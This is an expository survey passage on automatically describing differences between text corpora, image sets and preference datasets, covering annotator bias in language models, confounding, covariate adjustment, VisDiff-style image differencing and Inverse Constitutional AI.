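*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a good score can depend very little on the description. In the test it examines, a language model reads the name of an autoencoder feature and a short excerpt with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the name. On Neuronpedia, a public website for such features, most of the excerpts that activate a feature are centred on the token with the strongest activation. Chen tried a rule that ignores the name and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. The rule's accuracy, averaged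 over excerpts that should get a yes and those that should get a no, was 98%, compared with 84% for the language models. The website does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code.

The language models may not have used this cue, since they rarely followed it in the few excerpts where it pointed to the wrong answer. But 84% is weak evidence that a name is right if a rule that doesn't use the name can score higher. Chen therefore recommends reporting the best score possible without the description, and checking that shuffling the descriptions makes the score drop sharply. On excerpts cut at random places, one model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the features' true values when it was given the right names, and at 0.01 when the names were shuffled.

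The same check could work for corpora. If a description from an unrelated corpus pair separates A from B just as well, the original wording contributes nothing. But "is more helpful" might pass this check, because the phrase does lead the verifier to score answers by length. A user could detect this by comparing only answers of similar length.

### Differences that come from the verifier

Unequal verifier errors can create a difference between identical corpora, and such errors can come from a model's associations with a name or a style of writing. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They gave four models each statement without a party name and with each of four parties' names, and asked whether it was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The Greens' name raised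 the share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points, and the far-right Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9. If A and B contained the same statements, with the Greens' name in A and the Freedom Party's in B, "is positive about immigration" would have a rate difference of about 0.30.

In an earlier experiment with the same statements, party names also influenced human coders, but only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party had this effect. The models were influenced by the names of the two centrist parties as well.

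*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested nineteen models on short texts written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, with the same content in each version. On average, the models labelled the African American version as angry 15 percentage points more often and as professional in tone 77 points less often. The anger result is the clearer error, because the content is the same. "Professional" is vague enough that its meaning can include dialect, and a reader who saw only the description would not know that dialect had affected the label.

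### What blinding, a second judge and rewriting can repair

Blinding means hiding from the verifier which corpus a text comes from. Removing party names from the manifesto statements would eliminate the effect that Vallejo Vera and Driggers measured. But dialect is part of the text, so removing labels doesn't hide it. Rewriting every text in standard English would hide dialect, but could also remove differences in tone that the user wants to find.

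A second judge helps if the two judges make different mistakes. In Törnberg's dialect test, all 19 models, from nine organisations, erred in the same direction on anger and professional tone, so a majority vote would have repeated the error. He also warns that comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human labels is unlikely to reveal such biases. A more direct test is to change only the suspected cue, as he did, and see whether the verifier's answer changes. Ordinary human judges are also unreliable for some predicates. Zhong and colleagues note that only a legal expert can reliably decide whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable".

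Disagreement between judges may still reveal unclear wording. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used it to decide which parts of a scoring guide to rewrite. They split the instructions for scoring news summaries into criteria, had five models from three companies apply them, and had one of the five clarify the criteria they disagreed on most. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect, so choosing the disputed ones mattered. But agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). The judges had settled on a shared interpretation that was no closer to the experts'. The method did not clearly improve either kind of agreement on medical conversations or general dialogues.

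Splitting a description into single claims fixes the fees-and-service problem. Judging each claim in a separate call may also prevent a *halo effect*, in which one impression of a text influences every score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for this reason. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in 12 models that scored essays on several qualities. The measure tries to exclude the real tendency of good essays to be good in several ways, and the remaining correlation between scores averaged 0.26. Human raters also show the effect. In a comparison on two sets of essays, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters.

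Han and Kim found that listing the criteria separately, without clarifying them, slightly lowered agreement on the summaries, from 0.577 to 0.556. Each judge still gave one score for the whole list, so this does not directly test separate claims. Splitting a description into separate claims can also lose a finding that depends on their combination. "Praises the airline while describing a terrible flight" may indicate sarcasm, but neither half does so alone. Even after splitting, a single claim can still be confounded.

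### A third variable

Suppose that A and B are two models' conversations with users. Bullet lists appear in 50% of texts about coding and 10% of casual chats, and this is true of both models. But 80% of A's texts are about coding, compared with 20% of B's. The overall rates are

$$a = 0.80(0.50) + 0.20(0.10) = 0.42, \qquad b = 0.20(0.50) + 0.80(0.10) = 0.18.$$

"Uses bullet lists" has a rate difference of 0.24, although the two text distributions don't differ within either topic. The verifier has made no mistakes, and held-out texts with the same mix of topics would give the same result.

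The mix can even reverse a difference. In this variant, model A uses fewer lists in both topics, but the topic shares are the same as before:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45% | 55% |
| Chat | 5% | 15% |
| All texts | 37% | 23% |

This is known as Simpson's paradox. Calculating the rates for each topic reveals the problem. To get a single figure for each corpus, a user can average the two topic rates, using the same weights for A and B. If the topics are weighted equally, both corpora have a rate of 30% in the original example, while in the variant A has 25% and B has 35%.

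In one result that Zhong and colleagues discuss, women describing happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men did, by 0.08 in the human check. This doesn't establish that family matters more to women's relationships, because women may simply mention people of all kinds more often. If 60% of women's moments and 45% of men's mentioned somebody, and half of those mentions were of family, the rates would be 30% and 22.5%, a difference of 0.075. Comparing only moments that mention another person would test this explanation. Zhong and colleagues add that the crowdworkers who did the check may themselves associate women's activities with family, which would account for part of the difference.

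### Comparing within groups

The variable to hold constant, such as topic or year, is called a *covariate*. Xu and colleagues' adjustment compares texts within the groups that a covariate defines. Let $z_i$ be the value of an autoencoder feature for text $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the text is from A and 0 if it is from B, and let $g$ be the text's group, which contains $n_g$ texts. With $\bar z_g$ and $\bar y_g$ for the group's averages, the adjusted values and the text's weight are

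$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \bar z_g, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y_g, \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{n_g}.$$

In the original bullet-list example, let $z_i$ be 1 if a text contains a list. Among coding texts, those with lists are no more likely to come from A than those without, and the same is true of chats. So $\tilde z$ and $\tilde y$ are uncorrelated after the subtraction, and selecting the feature would not improve a regression's fit.

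Their version for differences that change direction between groups adds an *interaction term*, the product of the feature and the covariate. For a covariate $c$ that is 0 in one period and 1 in another, the regression predicts the corpus from

$$\beta z + \delta c + \gamma z c.$$

The feature's effect is $\beta$ in one period and $\beta+\gamma$ in the other. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, the effect changes from 1 to −1.

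Both steps contributed to the improvement from 0.39 to 0.73 in the test with rare topics, since subtracting group averages without reweighting scored 0.52. A language model that read 20 texts from the correct sides of each planted difference scored 0.72, so the full method did about as well as one could expect. The ordinary method's score of 0.39 was barely better than the 0.35 from describing a random split of 20 texts. Even when the relevant topics were as common as the others, the adjustment raised the score from 0.56 to 0.70.

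The interaction method did not help with rare topics (0.36). It adds a new set of features for every covariate, and most of their values are zero when a group is small. For reversed differences, it raised the F1 score from 0.36 to 0.58.

The expert ratings are less conclusive. Experts found the descriptions unique to the adjusted method more helpful for both the classroom data (3.00 against 2.33) and the congressional data (3.25 against 2.75). They rated seeing the rates for each group as more helpful for interpreting the adjusted method's classroom descriptions (3.50 against 2.33) but less helpful for interpreting its congressional ones (1.50 against 2.50). One expert explained that the congressional breakdown often only confirmed what they expected.

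The adjustment also failed to remove the best-known procedural difference in Congress. Both methods reported that Republicans request unanimous consent more often, by about seven percentage points. This is probably because subtracting group averages removes differences in how much each party talks about procedure, but not in what each party says about it. As the majority party, Republicans probably made more of these requests even when both parties were discussing procedure. A researcher who cares only about policy could leave out the procedural speeches.

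Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover which covariates matter or correct for those the researcher leaves out. If the researcher uses too many covariates, some groups will contain too few texts to compare. Adjusting for a covariate can also remove the difference a user wants to find. If one airline attracts more complaints because it flies older aircraft, comparing only flights on aircraft of the same age would hide a good reason to avoid that airline.

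### Association and cause

Readers can take the same sentence as a claim about the texts at hand, about the sources they came from, or about a cause. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example with high- and low-scoring essays | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| These texts differ | The high-scoring essays in this collection use the first person more often. | Accurate labels for all the texts |
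| The sources differ | High-scoring essays of this kind generally do so. | Held-out texts that represent the sources, and a correction for multiple tests |
| The feature is a cause | Writing in the first person raises an essay's score. | An experiment that changes the feature and as little else as possible |

The bullet-list finding is true of the texts, and also of their sources as long as the topic mix stays the same. The only mistake would be to conclude from it that model A prefers lists. Giving both models the same prompts would test that directly.

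Testing how a feature affects a reader or a classifier requires changing the texts. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers, extending the idea of deleting hyperlinks from messages marked as spam. It rewrites texts that contain a suspected shortcut to remove it. A program confirms that the feature is gone, and a separate language model checks that the meaning has not changed. The feature counts as a cause only if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the suspected label by more than a set minimum and the drop is statistically significant.

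*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes a similar experiment with human readers, on what makes comments at public meetings seem civil. Researchers would generate versions of a comment that differ mainly in one feature and show them to respondents at random. But changing only one feature is difficult. When Babbar and colleagues had ChatGPT's answers rewritten informally, the share containing technical references also fell by half.

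Experiments are worth running because plausible causes often turn out to be wrong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) investigates why language models behave as they do by editing prompts and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. The study classes a claim about an edit as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points. The false claims, which had all seemed promising enough to test, are about edits that changed it by 15 points or less.

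### When a confounded description is useful

A confounded description can still be what a user needs to know about a dataset. Jiang and colleagues searched a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, for features that often occur together. Question-and-answer features occurred with software features, and biographical features with features for category labels. Both patterns arise because the Pile contains many pages from Stack Exchange's programming forums and from Wikipedia, which lists categories on its articles. The patterns are weak evidence about software or biography, but knowing where the text comes from is useful to someone deciding what to train a model on.

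An accidental pattern in training data can also cause a model's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues searched the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model, and found that mathematics prompts in a particular format were associated with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model produced the phrase when given prompts in that format. A researcher who had dismissed the pattern as a formatting accident would have missed why the model did this.

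The same defence applies to the description about requests for unanimous consent, since it can alert anyone training a classifier on these speeches that the classifier may learn which party was in charge. It also applies to some restatements. "Is a review of a movie" only restated how researchers had collected SUBJ's subjective sentences, but the dataset's users had overlooked this. The defence does not cover differences that come from the verifier, because then the texts do not differ in the way described. For example, a model might find more anger in one dialect than in another even when the messages have the same meaning.

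## Describing differences between sets of images

The text systems' proposers and verifiers cannot read photographs. A system for images needs some way to show the proposer what is in the pictures, and some way to check a description against thousands of them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made the checking cheap. It gives images and sentences embeddings in the same space, and its training on captioned pictures places a picture close to its caption. The cosine similarity

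$$v(x,h)=\frac{e_x\cdot e_h}{\lVert e_x\rVert\,\lVert e_h\rVert}$$

therefore indicates how well the description $h$ fits the image $x$.

Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022), in *GSCLIP*, used CLIP to choose among candidate sentences. They made the candidates by filling templates with a dataset's own labels, as in "a photo of a cat with grass", and by having GPT-2 complete openings such as "a photo of a cat that". For each candidate, they subtracted the embedding of its negation ("without grass") from its own embedding, measured how far each image lay along the resulting direction, and ran a t-test on the values from A and B. They counted a sentence as right if it contained the label of either set. With an average of 66 template sentences to choose from, the top sentence was right for 30% of pairs, and at least one of the top five was right for 63%. Because the system writes its candidates without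 looking at the images, it can only find differences that the labels or GPT-2 supply.

### How VisDiff works

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, introduced VisDiff, which bases its candidates on the images. Ruiqi Zhong was on the team, and Lisa Dunlap later led the work on VibeCheck. VisDiff has five steps:

1. *Caption.* Draw 20 random images from each set. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes each one briefly, for example as "a cowboy riding a bucking horse at a rodeo".
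2. *Propose.* GPT-4 reads the 40 captions and lists ten concepts that are more likely to be true of A. Three rounds of captioning and proposing give 30 candidates.
3. *Score.* CLIP measures the similarity between each candidate and every image in both sets.
4. *Rank.* Sort the candidates by AUC, using these similarities as the scores.
5. *Filter.* A t-test removes candidates whose similarities do not differ significantly between A and B at the 5% level.

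GPT-4 is instructed to write phrases that could be captions, because CLIP has to match them with images. For example, it should write "baby animals" rather than "presence of baby animals".

VisDiff normally doesn't hold out images for testing. Three random samples of 20 from a set of 100 images cover about half of them ($1-0.8^3=0.49$), so the t-test reuses many images whose captions went to the proposer.

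### VisDiffBench

To compare designs, the researchers built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote pairs of phrases at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers downloaded the top 100 Bing results for each phrase. An easy pair contrasts dogs with cats in a park, a medium pair contrasts SUVs with sedans, and a hard pair contrasts men wearing Rolex watches with men wearing Omegas. The other 37 pairs, which mostly test style, contrast photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with sketches, foggy scenes and other variants.

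GPT-4 scores each description 1, 0.5 or 0 based on how well it matches the known difference. On 200 descriptions, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average scores of four people. The correlation for BLEU-4, a standard measure of word overlap, was only 0.14.

VisDiff's top description scored 61% on the hard pairs, 75% on the medium pairs and 88% on the easy ones. The best of its top five descriptions scored 80%, 86% and 99%. Because the scoring gives half marks, 61% is not the share of hard pairs that VisDiff solved. The task is also hard for people. When annotators looked at the images and wrote their own differences, these included the benchmark's answer 76% of the time across all 187 pairs.

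### Three proposers and three rankers

Dunlap and colleagues tried two alternatives to captions. One arranges the 40 images in a grid and gives the grid to a vision-language model, either LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-4V. The other averages the image embeddings in each sample, subtracts B's average from A's, and uses BLIP-2's language model to put the result into words.

They also tried two rankers that answer yes or no for each image, as a text verifier does. LLaVA-1.5 looks at the image itself, while Vicuna-1.5, a text-only model, reads its caption. The table gives the scores for the top description:

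| Proposer | Ranker | Style | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | CLIP | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Grid, GPT-4V | CLIP | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Grid, LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Subtracted embeddings | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Captions | yes or no, from image | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Captions | yes or no, from caption | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

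Subtraction did well only on style. The researchers explain that it works when A has an attribute that B lacks, since "clipart of an image" minus "an image" leaves "clipart". Most of the Bing pairs are instead like "cat" and "dog", where neither is the other with something added, so subtracting one from the other gives a vector that does not correspond to any concept the language model could name.

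The researchers attribute the grid's weaker results to the detail lost when 40 images are combined into one. They write that captions beat the other proposers by a large margin, but the margin was large only over LLaVA-1.5 and subtraction. Averaged over all 187 pairs, GPT-4V scored 0.78 and captions 0.75, and the gap of 0.04 on the hard pairs is two pairs out of 50. The researchers chose captions partly because they were also cheaper.

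The choice of ranker mattered more. On the hard pairs, both yes-or-no rankers did worse than GPT-4's own ordering, whose top description scored 0.54 with no ranker. The researchers attribute CLIP's advantage to its graded scores, which preserve small differences in fit that a yes or no discards. CLIP is also much faster. To test 30 candidates on 10,000 images, it computes 10,030 embeddings, whereas a yes-or-no ranker answers 300,000 questions.

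### What captions lose and what CLIP cannot judge

VisDiff failed to distinguish cupcakes topped with buttercream from cupcakes topped with fondant, because BLIP-2's captions were too generic to mention the topping. LLaVA-1.5 produced longer captions, averaging 391 characters compared with BLIP-2's 41, but the score on hard pairs fell to 0.51. A captioner processes one image at a time, so it cannot select the details that will matter in the comparison. GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions instead of the pictures, as in "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption".

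CLIP is poor at judging position, so it tends to rank a description such as "a plant to the left of the couch" low even when it is right. Small changes in wording can shift its scores considerably. It can also rank descriptions that are too narrow above better ones. When A showed birds in flight and B showed aeroplanes, it ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above "birds in flight".

VisDiff also can't report what share of each set a description is true of, such as 30% of A and 10% of B, because it uses a CLIP similarity score instead of a yes-or-no verifier. The score has no natural cut-off above which a description counts as true, though VisDiff can still use it to report an AUC.

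### ImageNetV2 and memorable photographs

In 2019, researchers built ImageNetV2 by following ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could, but models trained on ImageNet were 11% to 14% less accurate on the new images. VisDiff's top description of the new set was "photos taken from Instagram". For the class "horizontal bar", one description was "London 2012 Olympics". Upload records also indicate that the new images are more recent, since they went online between 2012 and 2014, while the originals all date from 2010 or earlier.

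Dunlap and colleagues suggest that social-media photography may explain some of the drop in accuracy. VisDiff also found more people in some classes of the new set, but this can explain only a small part of the drop, because ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was right for 67.2% of ImageNet images with people and 70.0% of those without.

Another application used LaMem, a dataset that records how well people recognise each image when they see it again. VisDiff compared the most memorable quarter of the images with the least memorable quarter. The memorable images more often showed people, close-ups and humorous scenes, while the forgettable ones more often showed landscapes and cities, which largely matches earlier research. CLIP then classified test images as memorable or forgettable with 89.8% accuracy by matching each one to the closest of 50 descriptions, 25 for each group. Many of the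 descriptions are near-duplicates, such as "cityscapes" and "urban cityscapes".

VisDiff can also compare image generators. The researchers gave two versions of Stable Diffusion the same prompts and checked the resulting descriptions on images from a second collection of prompts. Unexpectedly, version 2 produced more frames and borders. A program detected thick white lines in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) also compares images made from the same prompts, but it gives the images directly to a vision-language model and then uses CLIP to rank the model's proposals.

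### Richer descriptions and specialist models

*ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) describes each set separately before comparing them. In each round, a language model chooses a question, such as what colours the desert has, and a vision-language model answers it for ten random images. The language model condenses the answers into a claim, and a dictionary of related concepts supplies more general versions, such as "warm color" for "golden yellow". CLIP then checks the claims on the whole set, and the system keeps the most specific one that fits at least 80% of the images.

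When VisDiff's proposer was given these findings instead of captions, the top-1 score on the hard pairs rose from 0.61 to 0.66 and the top-5 score from 0.80 to 0.82. These are small gains on 50 pairs. The 80% rule also suits clean benchmark sets better than real ones, because a property found in 30% of A and 10% of B would not appear in either description.

General models can fail completely on specialist images. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, collected 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets that differ in some medical finding. VisDiff's top description scored 2%. The researchers then changed the system one part at a time:

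| System | Top description | Best of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 2% | 29% |
| with captions from a medical model | 10% | 78% |
| and a medical version of CLIP | 29% | 78% |
| and medical instructions | 30% | 84% |
| and images shown alongside captions | 33% | 87% |
| and earlier findings fed back to the proposer | 46% | 86% |
| and close-ups of relevant regions (RadDiff) | 47% | 90% |

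With the medical captions, the right answer was usually somewhere in the list of candidates, but ordinary CLIP rarely ranked it first. Replacing CLIP tripled the top-1 score without changing the quality of the candidates. Even the full system lists the right answer much more often than it ranks it first, so ranking remains the main weakness. On the 13 hardest pairs, the top description scored 23%.

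Shen and colleagues also used RadDiff to investigate how a classifier predicts race from chest X-rays. They compared the images that the classifier most confidently labelled White with those it most confidently labelled Asian. RadDiff mainly reported differences in the placement of medical devices and in how often the lungs looked normal. The researchers conclude that the classifier relies on such confounders, but confirming this would require editing the images.

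Comparing videos also requires finding the moments where a difference would show. *Video Action Differencing* (Burgess, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two videos of the same action, such as an expert's squat and a novice's, instead of two large sets. A language model first proposes differences, such as a deeper squat. CLIP then finds the relevant frames for each one, and a vision-language model compares them. The benchmark has 549 pairs of videos from fitness, sport, music and surgery, with 4,469 labelled differences. The researchers fixed the list of possible differences for each action in advance, partly with help from a trainer and a surgeon, because annotators might otherwise disagree about which ones matter.

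### Newer models and rare differences

In September 2026, *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* repeated the comparison of proposers with newer models. Its proposer is Qwen3-VL, which accepts many separate images at once, and its ranker is SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. The images show single objects, so that the system compares cars with cars. One version has no separate ranker and instead gives Qwen3-VL 100 images from each set, asking it to find and rank the differences itself. These are the top-1 scores:

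| Proposer | Web images | Driving images, sorted by human labels | Driving images, sorted by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Captions | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Subtracted embeddings | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Images, no separate ranker | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Captions and images now work about equally well as input, so captioning is no longer necessary, but a separate ranker still helps. The clearest evidence for the ranker is a test that shuffled A and B together until the two sets were statistically identical. The version without a ranker still reported the original difference 35% of the time, probably because it detected two kinds of image in the mixture and attributed one of them to A.

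Rare differences remain the main problem. VisDiff coped fairly well with noise. Its top-1 score on the hard pairs was 49% when a description fitted 70% of A and 30% of B, compared with 63% for clean sets. The later driving study added unrelated images to both sets. Scores held up until these made up about half of each set, then fell quickly, and no method reliably found very rare differences. In one driving dataset, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances, so three samples of 20 vehicles would include an ambulance only about 0.3% of the time.

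*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) avoids random sampling. A sparse autoencoder converts every image's CLIP embedding into features, and the system selects those whose values differ most between A and B. It names each feature with the closest words from a list of 20,000. Since some concepts have no feature, the system also trains a small classifier to find the ten images most typical of each set. BLIP-2 captions these images, and GPT-5-mini describes the difference. The 2022 text system used a classifier in much the same way to choose its proposer's input texts.

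In the benchmark, two sets might both show dogs, with a few surfboards in A and a few motorcycles in B. The distinguishing images make up between 5% and 50% of a set. The score is the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the true label. LatentDiff scored 0.55 with features alone and 0.68 with both methods, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff and 0.47 for an adapted GSCLIP. Using features alone took 0.96 hours, while VisDiff took 5.4 hours. However, related words can also raise the score, and LatentDiff's top five answers included the exact word only 24% of the time.

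Features also make very large comparisons practical. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) used them on more than 30 million images from four datasets and found, for example, that ImageNet has more plants and animals than the others. To look for bias in a dataset, *ConceptScope* (2025) uses GPT-4o to name such features from the images that activate them most. Flora and colleagues split ImageNet's more than a million training images in two and removed a different category from each half. Computing the embeddings took ten hours on one processor, after which each comparison took minutes. The average similarity score was 0.41, and the successes they report include "Builder" for a missing category of buildings.

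## Extracting principles from preference pairs

Chatbot developers collect *preference data*, in which each record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a person (or sometimes a model) preferred. They train a *reward model* to predict these preferences, then use it to score a chatbot's answers during training. Chatbot Arena ranks models using the same kind of data. The records don't include the reasons for the preferences, and inferring them by reading tens of thousands of pairs is impractical.

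The preferred and rejected responses in a preference dataset form two corpora, A and B. Each response in A is paired with a response in B to the same prompt. A system can then describe how A differs from B, as it would for two models' outputs.

### From a description to a rule for choosing

The description "preferred responses contain more examples" can be rewritten as the instruction "select the response that provides more examples". Researchers call such an instruction a *principle* and a list of them a *constitution*, after Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method for training models with written principles.

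A principle has to meet a higher standard than a description. Suppose the response with more examples wins in 55% of 2,000 pairs. That is more than four standard errors above one half, so it is almost certainly true that preferred responses tend to have more examples. But as a rule for predicting choices, this is wrong 45% of the time. A principle may also be irrelevant to some pairs, and two principles may favour different responses to the same prompt.

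A principle's *coverage*, $c$, is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its *accuracy*, $acc$, is the share of those pairs in which it picks the preferred response. The combined score that Kempf and colleagues criticised in model comparison then becomes $c\,(2 \cdot acc - 1)$. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) calls this score *strength* and defines it as coverage times Cohen's kappa. The two formulas agree if chance agreement is one half, because kappa then equals $(acc - 0.5)/0.5$, or $2 \cdot acc - 1$. In Chatbot Arena votes, the traits with the highest strength were more structured formatting (0.17) and more verbose answers (0.16).

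### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the short constitution that best enables a language model to reproduce the original choices:

$$\arg\max_{C}\; \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(C)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |C| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices, $p_M(C)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when it reads the constitution $C$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles, usually five. Their method, ICAI, proposes and verifies in five steps:

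1. *Generate.* A language model reads one pair and the choice, and proposes rules of at most ten words that begin "Select the response that". A second prompt asks for rules that pick out bad responses, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds.
2. *Cluster.* A program groups candidates with similar embeddings.
3. *Sample.* It keeps one random candidate from each cluster.
4. *Test.* For each pair and each principle, a language model votes for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle is not relevant.
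5. *Filter.* The program drops principles that do not help and those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

To evaluate the constitution, a model reads all of it and chooses a response in each pair. The table shows how often the model agrees with the original choices, averaged over six runs. The last column shows the score the model would get by reversing the choices it makes without a constitution.

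| Choices to reproduce | With constitution | Without | Without, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial: neutral tastes | 86.7% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Artificial: truthful, helpful, polite | 92.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Artificial: the opposite | 84.4% | 0% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval, human choices | 68.5% | 72.6% | 28.0% |
| AlpacaEval, choices flipped | 66.4% | 26.9% | 72.3% |

The neutral tastes include cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. This row is the clearest evidence that a constitution can carry information, since neither the model's own judgment nor its reverse comes close to 86.7%. However, each artificial dataset used the same 30 pairs to write the constitution and to test it. AlpacaEval, a set of human judgments of chatbot answers, had 65 pairs for writing the constitution and 65 held-out pairs for testing it.

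On the original AlpacaEval choices, the constitution slightly lowered agreement, because GPT-4o already shared most of these preferences. On the flipped choices it helped a great deal, and with 324 test pairs it still raised agreement from 33.8% to 61.5%. But reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have worked better. One constitution for the flipped data included a preference for "incorrect or nonsensical logic", and Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few such principles bring out an "opposite persona" in the model. Much of the gain may therefore come from telling the model to pick the worse response rather than from the particular principles.

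Picking principles at random from the clusters, instead of testing and filtering them, lowered agreement from 66.4% to 40.8% on the flipped AlpacaEval choices and from 86.7% to 51.7% on the neutral tastes. The drop is partly due to the design, because one of the two prompts deliberately asks for rules that favour bad responses, so an unfiltered list probably contains contradictory rules.

The researchers also used ICAI to study why some groups of people favour particular models. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious topics, participants born in one region ranked Mistral-7b unusually high. A constitution written from 30 of their choices mostly favoured concise answers. It reproduced 77.2% of those choices, compared with 58.3% without a constitution. But the researchers had selected pairs in which these participants preferred Mistral-7b, so any distinctive trait of that model's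 writing would predict the choices, whether or not the participants cared about it. Adding pairs in which the same people rejected Mistral-7b would help to separate the traits they cared about from the model's other traits.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many of ICAI's candidate principles were too narrow. One was to prefer the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Choosing a candidate at random from a cluster can select one this narrow, so they asked for more general principles and kept the one closest to the cluster's centre. In a second version, they also generated principles from groups of three similar pairs. On pairs with clearly different quality ratings, agreement rose from 71.2% to 73.8% with the first version and 76.2% with the second. On ordinary human choices about harmlessness, it stayed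 at about 60.7%. An unrelated constitution, with principles such as preferring cats over dogs, scored 56.6% on the same choices, so the content of the extracted principles accounted for at most about four points.

### Starting from features of the difference

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find features first and name them afterwards, as HypotheSAEs does. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response shows the trait more and negative if the second does.

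GPT-5 names each feature from five pairs with high values. A smaller model then judges, for 300 other pairs, which response fits the name better, and the researchers drop any feature whose values do not correlate significantly with these judgments. Finally, they estimate each remaining feature's effect on the choice:

$$\Pr(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

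where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The length term prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it tends to occur in longer answers.

The first two steps do not use the choices. They show which preferences a dataset could reveal, because a preference for a trait can affect the choices only if the two responses sometimes differ in that trait. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and often differ in whether they engage with a question. In another dataset, Community Alignment, one model wrote all the responses and was instructed to express diverse values. Those responses differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment.

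Across five of the seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, versus 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The gap was small for Chatbot Arena (0.700 versus 0.716) but large for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers (0.587 versus 0.789). So a few nameable traits account for most of what a reward model can predict in some datasets, but much less in others.

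Preferences also differ between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect found there. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets would train on conflicting signals. The researchers flipped the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. This shows that the feature identified choices that affect what a reward model learns.

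Some Community Alignment participants wrote down why they chose a response, so their explanations can be used to check whether such features match people's reasons. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model matched the explanation to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The active features are therefore related to the stated reasons, but the high rate for random features suggests that many of the matches are loose.

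Movva and colleagues also ran ICAI on five datasets and compared ten of its principles per dataset with ten of their own method's features. After controlling for length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the choices, against 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. With both sets in one regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, so each method found something that the other missed. ICAI's principles were broader (one example was answering the question with specifics) and did not include the Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers.

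### How a true difference becomes a misleading principle

Length can produce a false principle without any error by the verifier. Suppose that people choose the longer response 60% of the time and ignore formatting, and that the response with more formatting is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. "Select the response with more formatting" is then right in

$$0.8(0.6) + 0.2(0.4) = 0.56$$

of the pairs, and it would probably pass ICAI's filter. Where the formatted response is the shorter one, however, it wins only 40% of the time. A regression with a length term would find that formatting has no effect of its own.

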